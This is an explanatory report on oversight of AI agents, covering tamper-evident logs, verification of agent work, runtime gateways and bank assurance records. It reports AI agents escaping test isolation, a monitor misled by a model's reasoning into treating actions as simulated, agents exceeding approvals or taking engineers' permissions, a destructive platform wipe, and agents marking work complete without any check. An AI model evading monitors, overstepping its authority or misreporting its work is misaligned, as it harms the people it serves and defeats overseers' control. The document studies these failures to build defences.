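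Irregular informed the AI companies in late July. Willison notes that Google disclosed its incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. AISI was much faster. Its agents began misbehaving on 25 July, a general security alarm flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests had run. Its first search found six bad runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. An alarm on unexpected internet connections could have covered every run.

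An AI monitor that reads transcripts can also repeat the model's mistake. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic built new live monitors after the incidents. They catch this behaviour reliably, but that is weaker evidence of how well they would catch failures nobody has seen yet.

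Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. That is the simplest fix, but Irregular says some tests are less realistic without the internet. AISI is keeping the option of internet access, with tighter limits.

| Organisation | Reported response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirms isolation before every cybersecurity test; states limits as instructions; uses a live monitor that blocks an escape attempt, ends the run and alerts a person; asks outside testers to follow similar rules |
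| Irregular | Cut off internet access; plans to recheck scenarios and names before each run and to agree each set-up with customers in writing |
| Google | Worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes |
| Meta | Promised a full retrospective |
| AISI | Is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable; staff must now justify internet access |
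| OpenAI | Promised to review isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions in outside tests |

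## Signed and linked records of what an agent did

After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, investigators couldn't safely rely on an agent's own account of what it had done. They need a record that is independent of that account and that nobody can change undetected. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable because each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, the hashes no longer match.

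### One refund in five entries

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles a $140 claim. A supervisor approves only $110, but the agent pays $140. A separate program, the recorder, logs each step and gives each entry a fingerprint. A real log would use a modern hash, but this example uses a toy fingerprint that can be calculated by hand. The recorder multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the dollar amount in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits.

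| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Customer asks for $140 | 3 × 0 + 140 = 140 | 140 |
| 2. Policy decision | Refunds above $100 need a supervisor | 3 × 140 + 100 = 520 | 520 |
| 3. Approval | Supervisor approves $110 | 3 × 520 + 110 = 1,670 | 670 |
| 4. Tool call | Agent orders a payment of $140 | 3 × 670 + 140 = 2,150 | 150 |
| 5. Result | Bank confirms $140 | 3 × 150 + 140 = 590 | 590 |

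Suppose someone now changes the approval to $140 to hide the overpayment. The fingerprint of entry 3 should become 700, but the log still holds 670. If the forger corrects that number too, the fingerprint of entry 4 is wrong, because 3 × 700 + 140 gives 240 instead of 150. To make the log consistent again, the forger has to recompute the fingerprints of entries 3, 4 and 5. This changes the last fingerprint from 590 to 860, so an auditor who wrote down 590 the day before would notice.

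If nobody outside holds a copy of the last fingerprint, someone can rewrite the whole log and it will still pass every check. Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, a design record for the company's audit software, describes a chain that detects modified, deleted or reordered entries, but not the replacement of the whole chain. Cutting entries off the end can also go undetected, because the remaining entries form a valid log. Signatures make forgery harder, because a forger also needs the recorder's key.

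Verifying the log doesn't reveal actions that never reached the recorder. If the agent sends the customer another $140 using a payment credential that the recorder doesn't cover, the five fingerprints don't change, the log still passes verification, and only the bank statement shows both payments.

The untouched log is valid even though it records a mistake. It shows the order in which the recorder received the entries and, if they are signed, whose keys signed them. With an outside copy of the last fingerprint, a reader can also check that nobody has changed the entries since. The reader has to compare entries 3 and 4 to see that the payment exceeded the approval. The log can't show whether $100 was a sensible limit, or whether the supervisor was the person using the supervisor's key.

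### Soei: did anything check the agent's work?

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, build a log of this kind for coding agents. Both work at Intel. Their system, also called Soei, observes an agent without ever blocking or changing its work. Data passes through four layers:

1. Intake. Software reads the agent's session file and pairs each request, such as an edit, with the reply that shows whether it succeeded. A privacy filter then drops prompts, messages, commands and file contents. The design also replaces anything that looks like a password with a placeholder.
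2. Ledger. Soei stores the remaining events in a hash chain. Anyone who replays the ledger through the same version of the analysis gets the same result, and a later version with better rules can reprocess the old evidence.
3. Lineage and attribution. Soei works out which session last changed a file and which sessions later read it. It also estimates which part of the project each change belongs to, though Khan and K S haven't yet evaluated those estimates.
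4. Verification. Soei treats "done" as a claim, and looks for evidence that something checked the work.

The check has to be newer than the change it supports. Suppose the agent edits a program at 10:00, tests it at 10:05, and edits it again at 10:07. The test no longer counts because the code has since changed. The claim remains unverified until another check runs, and the design marks it as contested if that check fails.

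A computer can apply this invalidation rule just by reading the order of events, but only changes that Soei records can trigger it. If a payment provider altered its refund tool at 10:10, Soei would still show the work as verified.

Khan and K S tried the system on every VS Code Copilot agent session on Khan's workstation from April to October 2026. The 45 sessions contained 20,577 tool calls. The researchers divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 episodes included code edits. They used a set of rules to search for checks such as running the tests, building the program or opening the changed page in a browser. In 224 of the 893 episodes (25.1%), they found no check after the last edit using these rules.

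Khan inspected 30 random episodes with each label to see how often the rules were wrong. The "unverified" label was right in 25 of the 30 cases and the "verified" label in 29. If those rates hold for all 893 code-changing episodes, about 187 of the 224 labelled "unverified" and about 22 of the 669 labelled "verified" ended without a check of the final version. Together, that is about 209 episodes, or 23.4%. The samples were small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%.

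The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the rules put the unverified share at 42.1%, mostly because it didn't recognise informal checks. In the final analysis, only 4.5% of all checks were formal tests, while 40.3% were runs of the changed program.

The agent also marked 322 items on its own to-do lists as complete after editing files, and for 186 of them (57.8%) no check ran between the edit and the tick. This figure probably overstates the problem, because an agent may tick off several items and then test them all together, and Khan and K S didn't correct the figure for labelling errors.

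All the sessions come from one developer using one product, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The log also omits anything the developer tested by hand outside the agent, which makes the unverified share look too high. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent that runs a test, sees it fail and stops there counts as verified. This second error makes the unverified share look too low, and it may matter more.

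Two smaller findings support the design of the intake and lineage layers. The agent requested 3,548 edits, and 40 never succeeded. A log of requests alone would have shown those 40 as done, which is a good reason to log the result of a refund separately from the tool call. In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that the other had last changed. A rule that linked sessions starting within ten minutes of each other's end found only six of these pairs, because the typical gap between writing and reading was almost nine days. An investigator tracing a fault therefore has to follow the files rather than rely on the timing of the sessions.

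### Two designs that act before the agent does

Soei could reveal the $140 refund afterwards but couldn't stop it. Two other designs put a check between the agent and its tools that can block a tool call, much as a release system can refuse an unapproved configuration.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes AgentBound, a framework that checks each action against three authorities. The delegation defines what the agent's credentials permit. The owner's signed rules set out what the owner wants, such as a supervisor's approval for amounts above $100. A contract from the site that will carry out the action describes the action's effects, including whether they are reversible. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies. A supervisor can satisfy a review but can't raise the limit on the agent's credential.

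A receipt records the result, the action, the three judgements and the version of each set of rules. The agent signs the receipt, then a separate service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor can retrieve those versions of the rules and rerun the decision to check whether the result is the same. The service creates the receipt when it finishes judging the action, so the shop still needs the bank's reply to know whether the payment went through.

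AgentBound also gives an agent that runs every night a new short-lived permission each time, tied to the owner's latest rules, so a policy change takes effect on the next run. The system is still only a design. The paper describes a benchmark for measuring how many violations get past the service, but reports no results.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, tie more of the process together. They work for the company AlphaBitCore. Their single object contains a contract (who may do what, under which policy and until when), a signed stream of events, and everything needed to replay the run, including the tools' original responses. A program accepts the object only if it is well formed and meets five conditions:

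- The run started with an authorisation that nobody had revoked and that hadn't expired.
- A gateway allowed every action that had an outside effect, and the action stayed within the permitted scope.
- No recorded effect followed a refusal.
- The hashes and signatures in the event stream match.
- The replay data matches the hash stored with each event.

The $140 refund would fail the scope condition, provided the gateway had included the supervisor's $110 limit in what it allowed. Replay repeats the run from stored responses, so it doesn't show that the agent would do the same thing today.

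Rhodes and Kang prove a bound on the chance that an attacker gets a bad run accepted. Leaving out the cryptographic terms, which are tiny, the bound is

ε(unrecorded effect) + ε(undeclared input) + ε(clock fault),

where each ε is the probability of that failure in the deployment. If one run in 1,000 has an effect that escapes the recorder, the bound can't fall below 0.1%, however strong the signatures are. So the security of the whole scheme rests mostly on ordinary engineering, such as who holds which credential.

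They also tested a prototype on a single machine. It rejected every record in 10,000 trials of each type of attack, such as replacing, reordering or deleting events, and it rejected none of the untouched records. As they acknowledge, this follows from how the hashes work, just as it does in the refund log. The simulated attempts to bypass the gateway still left events for the program to inspect, so the test provides little evidence about actions that nobody logged.

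### Getting every action into the log

A log is complete only if the agent cannot act without being recorded. In Proof of Execution, one component holds the only credentials that can change anything, and it must receive a signed confirmation from the recorder before making a change. The shop can test this by trying to make a payment with the agent's own credential. The payment should be refused. An agent that takes on an engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS, would fail this test.

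The log also has to be out of the agent's reach, for example in a separate account where the recorder can add entries but not change them. Sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour would expose later rewriting. Comparing the log with the bank statement every day still seems worth doing, because none of the other measures could catch a payment made by a route nobody knew about.

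In Rhodes and Kang's measurements, their checks raised the time for a single action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and for a batch of 50 from 61.2 to 63.9. Customers wouldn't notice this delay, because a language model often takes seconds to answer. A recorder outage is more serious, because if every refund has to wait for the recorder, the shop can't pay any refunds until someone repairs it.

Logs need little storage if they leave out content. Khan and K S reduced about five months of one developer's sessions from 76 megabytes to 15, and a laptop could verify the whole chain in a third of a second. Rhodes and Kang estimate that 10,000 runs a day would need about 330 megabytes over 30 days. That excludes the stored tool responses, which they say may add ten to a hundred times as much, or roughly 3 to 33 gigabytes.

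Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to reduce. In Khan and K S's raw session files, 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like a password or access key. Nearly all of them were the agent's own messages and commands, because agents repeat the secrets they are given. The Soei ledger contained no such text because the filter had removed the content first. But an auditor who has only that ledger can't see what the agent read or wrote, and a replay in Proof of Execution needs that material.

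For the refund agent, the material would include names, addresses and complaints. One compromise is to store it separately with an expiry date and put only a salted hash of it in the log. A salted hash is computed from the text plus a random string, which makes the text much harder to guess from the hash. The shop can then delete a customer's data without breaking the chain, but it can't replay that refund afterwards.

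IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, raises another objection to central logs: the operator could silently alter or omit entries. It proposes signed receipts that outsiders can verify offline. If someone else keeps a copy of a receipt, the operator can't later deny having issued it, but the operator can still fail to issue a receipt in the first place.

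### Can the record answer a question?

An organisation can have a complete, intact log and still be unable to answer an auditor's questions. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that evidence is sufficient because a log exists. One of its examples is a Claude Code session in February 2026 that wiped DataTalks.Club's online platform, including two and a half years of students' submissions. The public reports document the destructive command, but no single record shows under what rules anyone had authorised it.

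Solozobov's method starts with a specific question about one decision, then checks seven properties of the evidence, including who acted, under which policy, on what basis and on which data. A property scores 1 if the records fully establish it, 0 if they can't, and usually 0.5 if they establish part of it. The average is the completeness score.

An average score can hide an important gap. If the refund records establish everything except which version of the policy applied, they score 6/7, or 86%, but the shop still can't say whether the $100 limit was in force that day. Solozobov avoids this by rating an organisation at the level of its weakest property among those needed to answer the auditor's questions. His five maturity levels run from assembling evidence by hand after a complaint to continuously monitoring whether the evidence is still sufficient.

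Solozobov ran his software on 140 invented scenarios. Completeness was 94.3% when a person approved the actions and everything ran on one platform, but only 53.6% when several agents worked across platforms. Conventional software with explicit rules scored 100%. As Solozobov says, these figures describe how the software treats its own test cases, so they are not a guide to real companies. The scoring method also counts the model's hidden reasoning as fully documented if the records show the model's inputs, constraints and permitted outputs.

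The fourth maturity level seems the most useful to copy, because it involves testing the records against a set of questions. The shop could pick ten old refunds and ask someone who wasn't involved to find out, from the records alone, who approved each one and under which version of the policy.

### Microsoft's policy, control, visibility and proof

Vendors now sell or give away many of these tools. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes a 2026 scheme with four functions. Policy sets the rules, control enforces them while the system runs, visibility captures what the system does, and proof turns that data into evidence for auditors. The scheme covers nine areas, including data, security, identity and agents.

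Microsoft's AI Gateway can sit between agents and their tools to check identities, limit usage and keep an audit log without changing the agent's code. Separate guardrails can inspect the user's request, the agent's tool call, the tool's response and the final answer, according to Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*. For the refund agent, the tool call matters most because it comes just before the money moves.

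In April 2026, Microsoft also released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of programs for checking and logging agents' actions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) repeats the company's figure that 99% of policy checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Rhodes and Kang's figure of about 2.7 milliseconds includes sealing the record, so the two aren't comparable.

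*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026), written by the toolkit's creator, describes a "Decision Bill of Materials". It collects the policy checks, earlier actions and log entries behind a decision, and scores how much of the evidence was available. This is useful, but Solozobov's warning about averages may apply to the score too. The toolkit's demonstration of refund-fraud prevention can run without a live model. In that mode it shows that the rules work on prepared cases, but not how they would cope with a real agent. Siddique also says the toolkit doesn't guarantee compliance with any regulation.

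The technical documents are more modest than the marketing. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* calls for a "tamper-proof log", although the company's own design record promises only to detect certain kinds of tampering. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, which is still a draft, shows how much depends on the details:

- The hash doesn't cover every field. In version 1.0 it leaves out the approver's identity, the policy version and the fingerprint of the action's arguments, so someone could change the name of the supervisor who approved the refund without breaking the chain. The policy decision isn't on the list of hashed fields either. Microsoft plans to cover the first three in version 1.1. Until then, a company could copy all of them into the general data field, which the hash does cover.
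- Logging must never hold up a decision. When the queue of governance events is full, the software discards the oldest and counts the loss. The default queue holds 1,024 events, and after repeated failures exports pause for 60 seconds. Even if events simply wait in the queue during the pause, it overflows once the agents produce more than about 17 events a second.

Proof of Execution does the opposite and blocks the action until the recorder has sealed the entry. Waiting seems right for a $140 refund, but if an agent only searches a product catalogue, losing a few entries during an outage is probably better than stopping work.

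According to Siddique, the toolkit's checks and log can also run in the same process as the agent. That makes them fast, but an agent that can run its own code there might be able to switch off the checks or edit the log. A separate gateway is safer for agents that write and run code.

Another weakness of Agent 365, Microsoft's paid system for managing a company's agents, is that it doesn't cover every agent. TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 E7 adds AI governance; prices draw critiques* reports that the research firm Gartner called it a work in progress in March 2026. Agents built before Microsoft introduced its registration system couldn't receive an identity afterwards, so Agent 365's policies didn't apply to them unless someone rebuilt them.

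## A single assurance record for each agent in a bank

Besides logging what an agent did, a bank has to state what the agent may do and how well that limit has been tested. This is hard when the number of agents grows quickly. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. Hsu and colleagues argue that many financial institutions struggle to say which agents they have in production, what those agents may do and what contains them.

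A working draft of September 2026 proposes one record for each agent, called the Agent Reliability Profile. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the proposal. The draft's lead author, Mike Hsu, is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States.

### What the record contains

A Profile makes one claim, which is that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. For a deployment *D*, the scope of the claim is

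*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*),

and the issued record is

*P*(*D*) = {*S*(*D*), *E*, *F*, *V*, *I*}.

The draft briefly describes a hypothetical agent that deals with payment exceptions, which are payments that need repair before they can go through.

| Symbol | Meaning | Payment-exceptions agent |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | The deployment identity | One combination of model, tools, credentials, environment and owner |
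| *T* | Autonomy tier | T2: a person approves every material action |
| *O* | Operational design domain, the setting in which the claim holds | Payment exceptions at this bank |
| *A*⁺ | Permitted classes of action | Read, analyse, draft, write to internal records |
| *A*⁻ | Prohibited classes of action | Move funds, communicate outside the bank |
| *C* | Control envelope, the safeguards around the agent | Human approval; software that blocks forbidden actions |
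| *E* | Evidence, with a source label on each field | Settings, test results, approval logs |
| *F* | Floors, the pass-or-fail conditions, and their status | No attempt to move funds |
| *V* | Validity: an end date and the changes that end it sooner | A new model version suspends the record |
| *I* | Issuer, subject, method, format version and signatures | The accountable owner signs |

Hsu and colleagues don't list floors for this agent, so the floor in the table follows their example of an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts.

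Each claim in the scope can turn out to be false. The claim about actions is false if the agent's credential allows anything outside *A*⁺, even if the agent has never used that permission. The prohibited set is therefore strictly redundant, but testers can use it to decide what to try. The claim about the setting is false if the agent keeps operating outside it, and the claim about controls is false if a documented control is missing from the running system.

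The source labels show whether someone measured an entry, compared it with the deployed settings, took it from a signed document or only vouched for it, or whether there is no evidence for it. An entry of "read-only access" could come from a policy or from a failed attempt to write, and anyone relying on the record needs the label to tell which.

### Autonomy, actions and controls

The five autonomy tiers depend on what the agent does and on who takes over when it can't continue.

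| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one by one | The person, continuously |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, continuously |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set hazards | The person, after a handover |
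| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |
| U | Unprofiled: the limits or the fallback are unspecified | Undefined |

An agent belongs in T2 only if its approval logs show real review. Hsu and colleagues think a well-designed T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent, despite having more autonomy, because a T3 agent depends on a person who may have had nothing to do for hours.

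The twelve action classes rise roughly in order of how hard the action is to undo and how much harm it can do.

| Class | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|
| A1 Read; A2 Analyse | There is nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person; A4 Recommend | Yes, fully |
| A5 Write to internal records | Yes |
| A6 Submit or commit internally, such as closing a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate outside the bank | With difficulty |
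| A8 Make a bounded transaction, such as blocking a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | No, and the filing has legal effect |
| A11 Change access rights or infrastructure | No, and the change can create further risks |
| A12 Create agents or delegate to them | The action extends what the system can do |

The low rating for reading leaves out data theft through security flaws, which the draft puts out of scope. That is a significant omission, given flaws like EchoLeak. The Profile does record data sensitivity separately, as one of six "modifiers" beside the tier.

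The draft's catalogue of 55 controls has six layers:

- Model: the agent writes a plan before acting, flags irreversible steps and refuses work outside its scope.
- Tools: credentials are narrow, transactions have caps, and dangerous tools are absent.
- Harness: the software holds actions for approval, logs every tool call and limits the length and cost of a session.
- Environment: a sandbox, network limits and rollback contain the damage.
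- Between agents, where there are several: rules cover messages, delegation and the spread of failures.
- Control plane, where agents come from a shared platform: the platform registers agents and tools, tracks versions and requires an evaluation before anyone publishes them.

The Profile records which controls a bank has chosen and whether they work, but not which ones the bank needs. A bank could therefore issue an accurate Profile for a poorly contained agent.

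Floors are stricter because an agent that fails one gets no Profile, however good its other results. This means a high average can't hide a serious failure, which it could have done in the GPT-4o launch decision. One floor for the financial-crime agent is that it must not invent facts when drafting a report.

The strength of the evidence from a floor of zero failures depends on the number of tests. If an agent attempts a forbidden transfer in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a 3% rate would pass 100 tests about 5% of the time, but would attempt about 30 forbidden transfers a day if it handled 1,000 live cases. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Hsu and colleagues list the right number of repeated tests as an open question.

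### What each level lets a bank claim

The form of the record stays the same while the evidence behind it gets stronger.

| Record | What happens | What the bank may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Asserted | Software compiles the bank's documents and settings without running the agent | This is what it believes it has deployed | That anyone has tested the agent |
| Level 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions | That the tester was independent |
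| Level 3, Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests there | The same, with an outsider as tester | That the agent compares well with others |
| Benchmarked (a separate flag) | An outside assessor runs the agent in a shared environment with hidden, changing tasks | A result comparable with other institutions' results | Any extra assurance about live use |

The comparability flag is separate because a shared environment makes results easier to compare but is less like the bank's own systems. A shared environment could still help a small bank that can't afford to run its own tests.

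Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each get their own level, and the lowest of the four is the headline level. If an assessor has verified everything except autonomy, which the bank tested itself, the levels are (2, 3, 3, 3) and the headline is Level 2. Even at Level 3, the evidence on autonomy must include the bank's own approval logs, because no outside test can show how its reviewers behave on an ordinary day.

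A pass is weak evidence unless the record also shows what the tests covered. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a similar record, a Trust Certificate that ties test results to one version of an agent and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. They generated 1,800 test scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare, and measured how well these covered 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios built from a structured description of the industry's rules reached 48.3% coverage, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. The structured method's advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

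### How independent is Level 3?

At Level 3, an outsider runs the same test software under the same rules as the bank did at Level 2. The outsider has less reason to overlook a failure, but any blind spot in the software remains. Hsu and colleagues haven't settled who would qualify as an assessor, how to handle conflicts of interest, or whether assessors would work on site.

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators broader access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of the evaluation group METR would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group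 works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Employee-like access should let METR look for problems that a fixed set of tests would miss. A Level 3 assessor also signs a separate report, but the draft doesn't require the bank to publish it. However, a bank's supervisor has the legal power to examine any Profile, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

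The two arrangements also concern different things, since a favourable METR report on Claude wouldn't show what a payments agent built on Claude can do with a particular bank's credentials. Such a report would count in the Profile as useful background evidence about the model.

### The payment agent from design to operation

With the draft's tools filling in the details, the payment-exceptions agent would go through these steps:

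1. Risk appetite. The bank rules out autonomous movement of funds and requires a person's approval for any message to a customer.
2. Configuration comparison. A program called the Profile Builder reads the policies, tool settings and credentials, and lists any conflicts. The accountable owner resolves or accepts each one, then signs a Level 1 Profile.
3. Tests. A second program, the Profile Validator, runs the agent on ordinary cases, hostile inputs, broken tools and requests outside its scope. One useful case would be an exception that the agent could close only by sending money. If the agent meets its floors, the bank can issue a Level 2 Profile.
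4. Approval. The bank's governance committee decides whether this evidence is good enough for live use.
5. Runtime block. The agent's credential refers to the Profile, so the payments platform can look up what the agent may do. When the agent tries to move funds, the control software blocks the call and logs it.
6. Monitoring. The vendor releases a new model version, which is on the list of invalidating changes. The bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

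The blocked call in step 5 shows that the control worked, but also that the agent tried something it should have refused. If the agent had passed a floor against such attempts in testing, those results may not carry over to live work. Hsu and colleagues allow live records either to support the claim or to void it, but they don't say how many blocked attempts are too many. The bank should choose that number before release, when nobody is under pressure to explain an attempt away.

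Suspending the Profile doesn't stop the agent either, because the Profile describes controls but doesn't enforce them. The payments platform has to refuse a credential whose Profile is suspended. Otherwise the committee could see a warning in its inventory while the agent keeps running on the new model.

### Adding a fund-transfer tool

Suppose the bank now gives the agent a fund-transfer tool so that it can send the corrected payments itself. The model doesn't change, but under the draft's rules, adding a more consequential class of action ordinarily voids the Profile. The bank then needs a new one, though it can reuse some of the evidence.

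| Evidence | Effect of the new tool | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | It bars autonomous transfers but leaves approved ones unclear | The governance committee decides whether to allow them |
| Permitted and prohibited actions | Moving funds is still on the prohibited list | The owner rewrites both lists if the committee agrees |
| Configuration comparison | It omits the new tool and credential | The owner reruns the comparison and signs again |
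| Tests that required the agent to refuse transfers | The right answer has changed for some cases | Testers rewrite and rerun them |
| Tests of reading, analysing and drafting | They are partly reusable, but the new tool may change how the agent works | Testers repeat a sample |
| Approval logs | They show how reviewers handled internal notes, not payments | The owner collects new evidence from reviewers |
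| Vendor's evaluation of the product | It still applies to reconciliation, but may not cover transfers | The owner checks its scope |
| Level 3 report, if there is one | It describes the old deployment | The outside assessor tests again |

The refusal tests need the most care. Before the change, an agent passed if it declined to send money. Now it should prepare a transfer for approval in some cases and decline in others, such as when the amount is above its limit. Rerunning the old tests unchanged would fail an agent that correctly prepared a transfer, and might lead someone to drop the tests altogether.

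The agent still handles payment exceptions, but its setting changes as well, because the draft's definition of a setting includes the consequences of failure. A wrong internal note can be corrected, but the money from a wrong transfer may never be recovered. Hsu and colleagues consider a system that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval riskier, judged by its actions alone, than a fully autonomous agent that only reads. A cap on each transfer and a second approver, both enforced by the tool, would help more than another instruction to the agent.

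The order of these steps also matters, because if an engineer activates the credential before the new Profile is ready, the agent can move money while no valid evidence covers it. The old block should stay in place until the committee has approved the change and the owner has signed the new record.

### One record for a whole platform

Banks whose staff build agents on a shared platform would struggle to prepare a full record for each agent. Stripe, a payments company, connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams change their agents continually. Hsu and colleagues say JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms.

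The draft proposes a Platform Baseline Profile for these cases, which limits everything built on the platform. No agent can exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a set approval point, use forbidden classes of action, or reach data outside its authorised context. Software has to enforce these limits because a written policy wouldn't prevent breaches. The platform also needs a closed list of tools, version control, a permanent record of what each session could do, and a map of which agents depend on which components.

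Each agent still gets its own Profile, but the Profile refers to the platform's controls instead of describing them again. An outside assessor could verify the platform once at Level 3, while software produced most of the agents' Level 1 Profiles from their settings. That would save a lot of work. But the platform's record covers only containment, so an agent could stay within every limit and still repair payments badly.

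Relying on a shared platform Profile also concentrates the risk. If one session exceeds the ceiling, the platform's Profile is void, and so is the Profile of every agent that relies on it. In a bank with 5,000 such agents, one serious fault would void 5,000 records in a day. That may be the right result, since the fault could affect all of them, but the bank needs a plan for which agents to stop first.

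The draft is less clear about ordinary updates. In one passage, a material change to the platform voids every Profile based on it. In another, the dependency map should limit the effect to agents that use the changed part. The second rule seems more workable for a change to a single tool. But if the map misses a dependency, some agents will keep a valid-looking Profile based on old evidence.

### Why certified agents can be unsafe together

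Several agents can together do something that none could do alone. In Hsu and colleagues' example, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents may acquire abilities that no single agent has and that nobody approved.

Suppose a fraudster emails a bank with a new account number for a supplier. One agent copies the number into the case notes. A second relies on the notes to draft a payment. A third sends any payment below $10,000 that matches the notes. Each agent can pass its own tests because it handles its input correctly, but together they pay the fraudster because none of them is responsible for checking where the account number came from.

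The draft therefore requires a combined Profile for such a system. The Profile covers all the agents' settings, the channel between them, who may delegate to whom, and any action that becomes possible only when the agents work together. Testers must then run the whole chain. In the fraud example, they would plant a false account number at the start and see whether money left at the end.

A bank cannot test every possible combination of agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. The bank can reduce the number of combinations it has to test by blocking communication between agents unless someone has approved and tested the connection. Approval and testing also have to cover indirect connections, such as the one in the fraud example, where the agents interact only through the case notes.

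This covers agents that one bank controls. When its agent deals with another company's agent, the bank can't inspect or stop the other agent. Reid and colleagues treat such interactions as a separate tier of governance that depends on shared rules. The bank could use a Profile to tell the other company what the bank's agent may do, but neither company's record would cover the interaction.

### What regulators currently ask for

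American regulators don't require a record of this kind. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued in April 2026 with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should manage quantitative models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

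Banks therefore still have to manage the risk. The exclusion also has limited effect because SR 26-2 isn't binding even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act on violations of law or unsafe practices. On combined risk, it advises banks to consider how models interact and whether they rely on the same data or assumptions, and this advice would suit agents well.

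Hsu and colleagues wrote that the exclusion had left a gap in supervisors' expectations. The OCC later filled part of that gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the Trump administration's term for AI.

The framework covers agents, and much of it resembles the draft. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports the OCC's warnings that clicking a button isn't necessarily meaningful oversight, and that a simple agent able to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that banks may need approval records to show that oversight worked, and activity records to show that an agent stayed within its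 authority. A Profile and its supporting files would hold much of this evidence. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, together with banks and technology companies, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Under this design, software checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before an action goes ahead, and keeps a tamper-evident log. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR also sets out how institutions can trigger a human review.

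Hsu and colleagues call SAFR more prescriptive than the Profile. That is a fair description of the design, since SAFR specifies which checks should run while the Profile records whatever the bank has chosen. However, SAFR imposes no legal requirements, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. A bank could use the Profile to state the limits and a system like SAFR to enforce them.

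### Can banks renew the records fast enough?

Agents change often, and in both of the draft's detailed examples a Profile lasts a month at most. A simple model shows when renewal falls behind. Suppose that changes which void the Profile arrive at random, once every *m* days on average, and that each renewal takes *r* days and starts again if another change arrives. The Profile is valid on a given day only if no such change has occurred in the previous *r* days. The share of days with a valid Profile is therefore

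*e*^(−*r*/*m*), where *e* ≈ 2.718.

| Average time between changes | Time to renew | Share of days with a valid Profile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | 85% |
| 10 days | 5 days | 61% |
| 10 days | 20 days | 14% |

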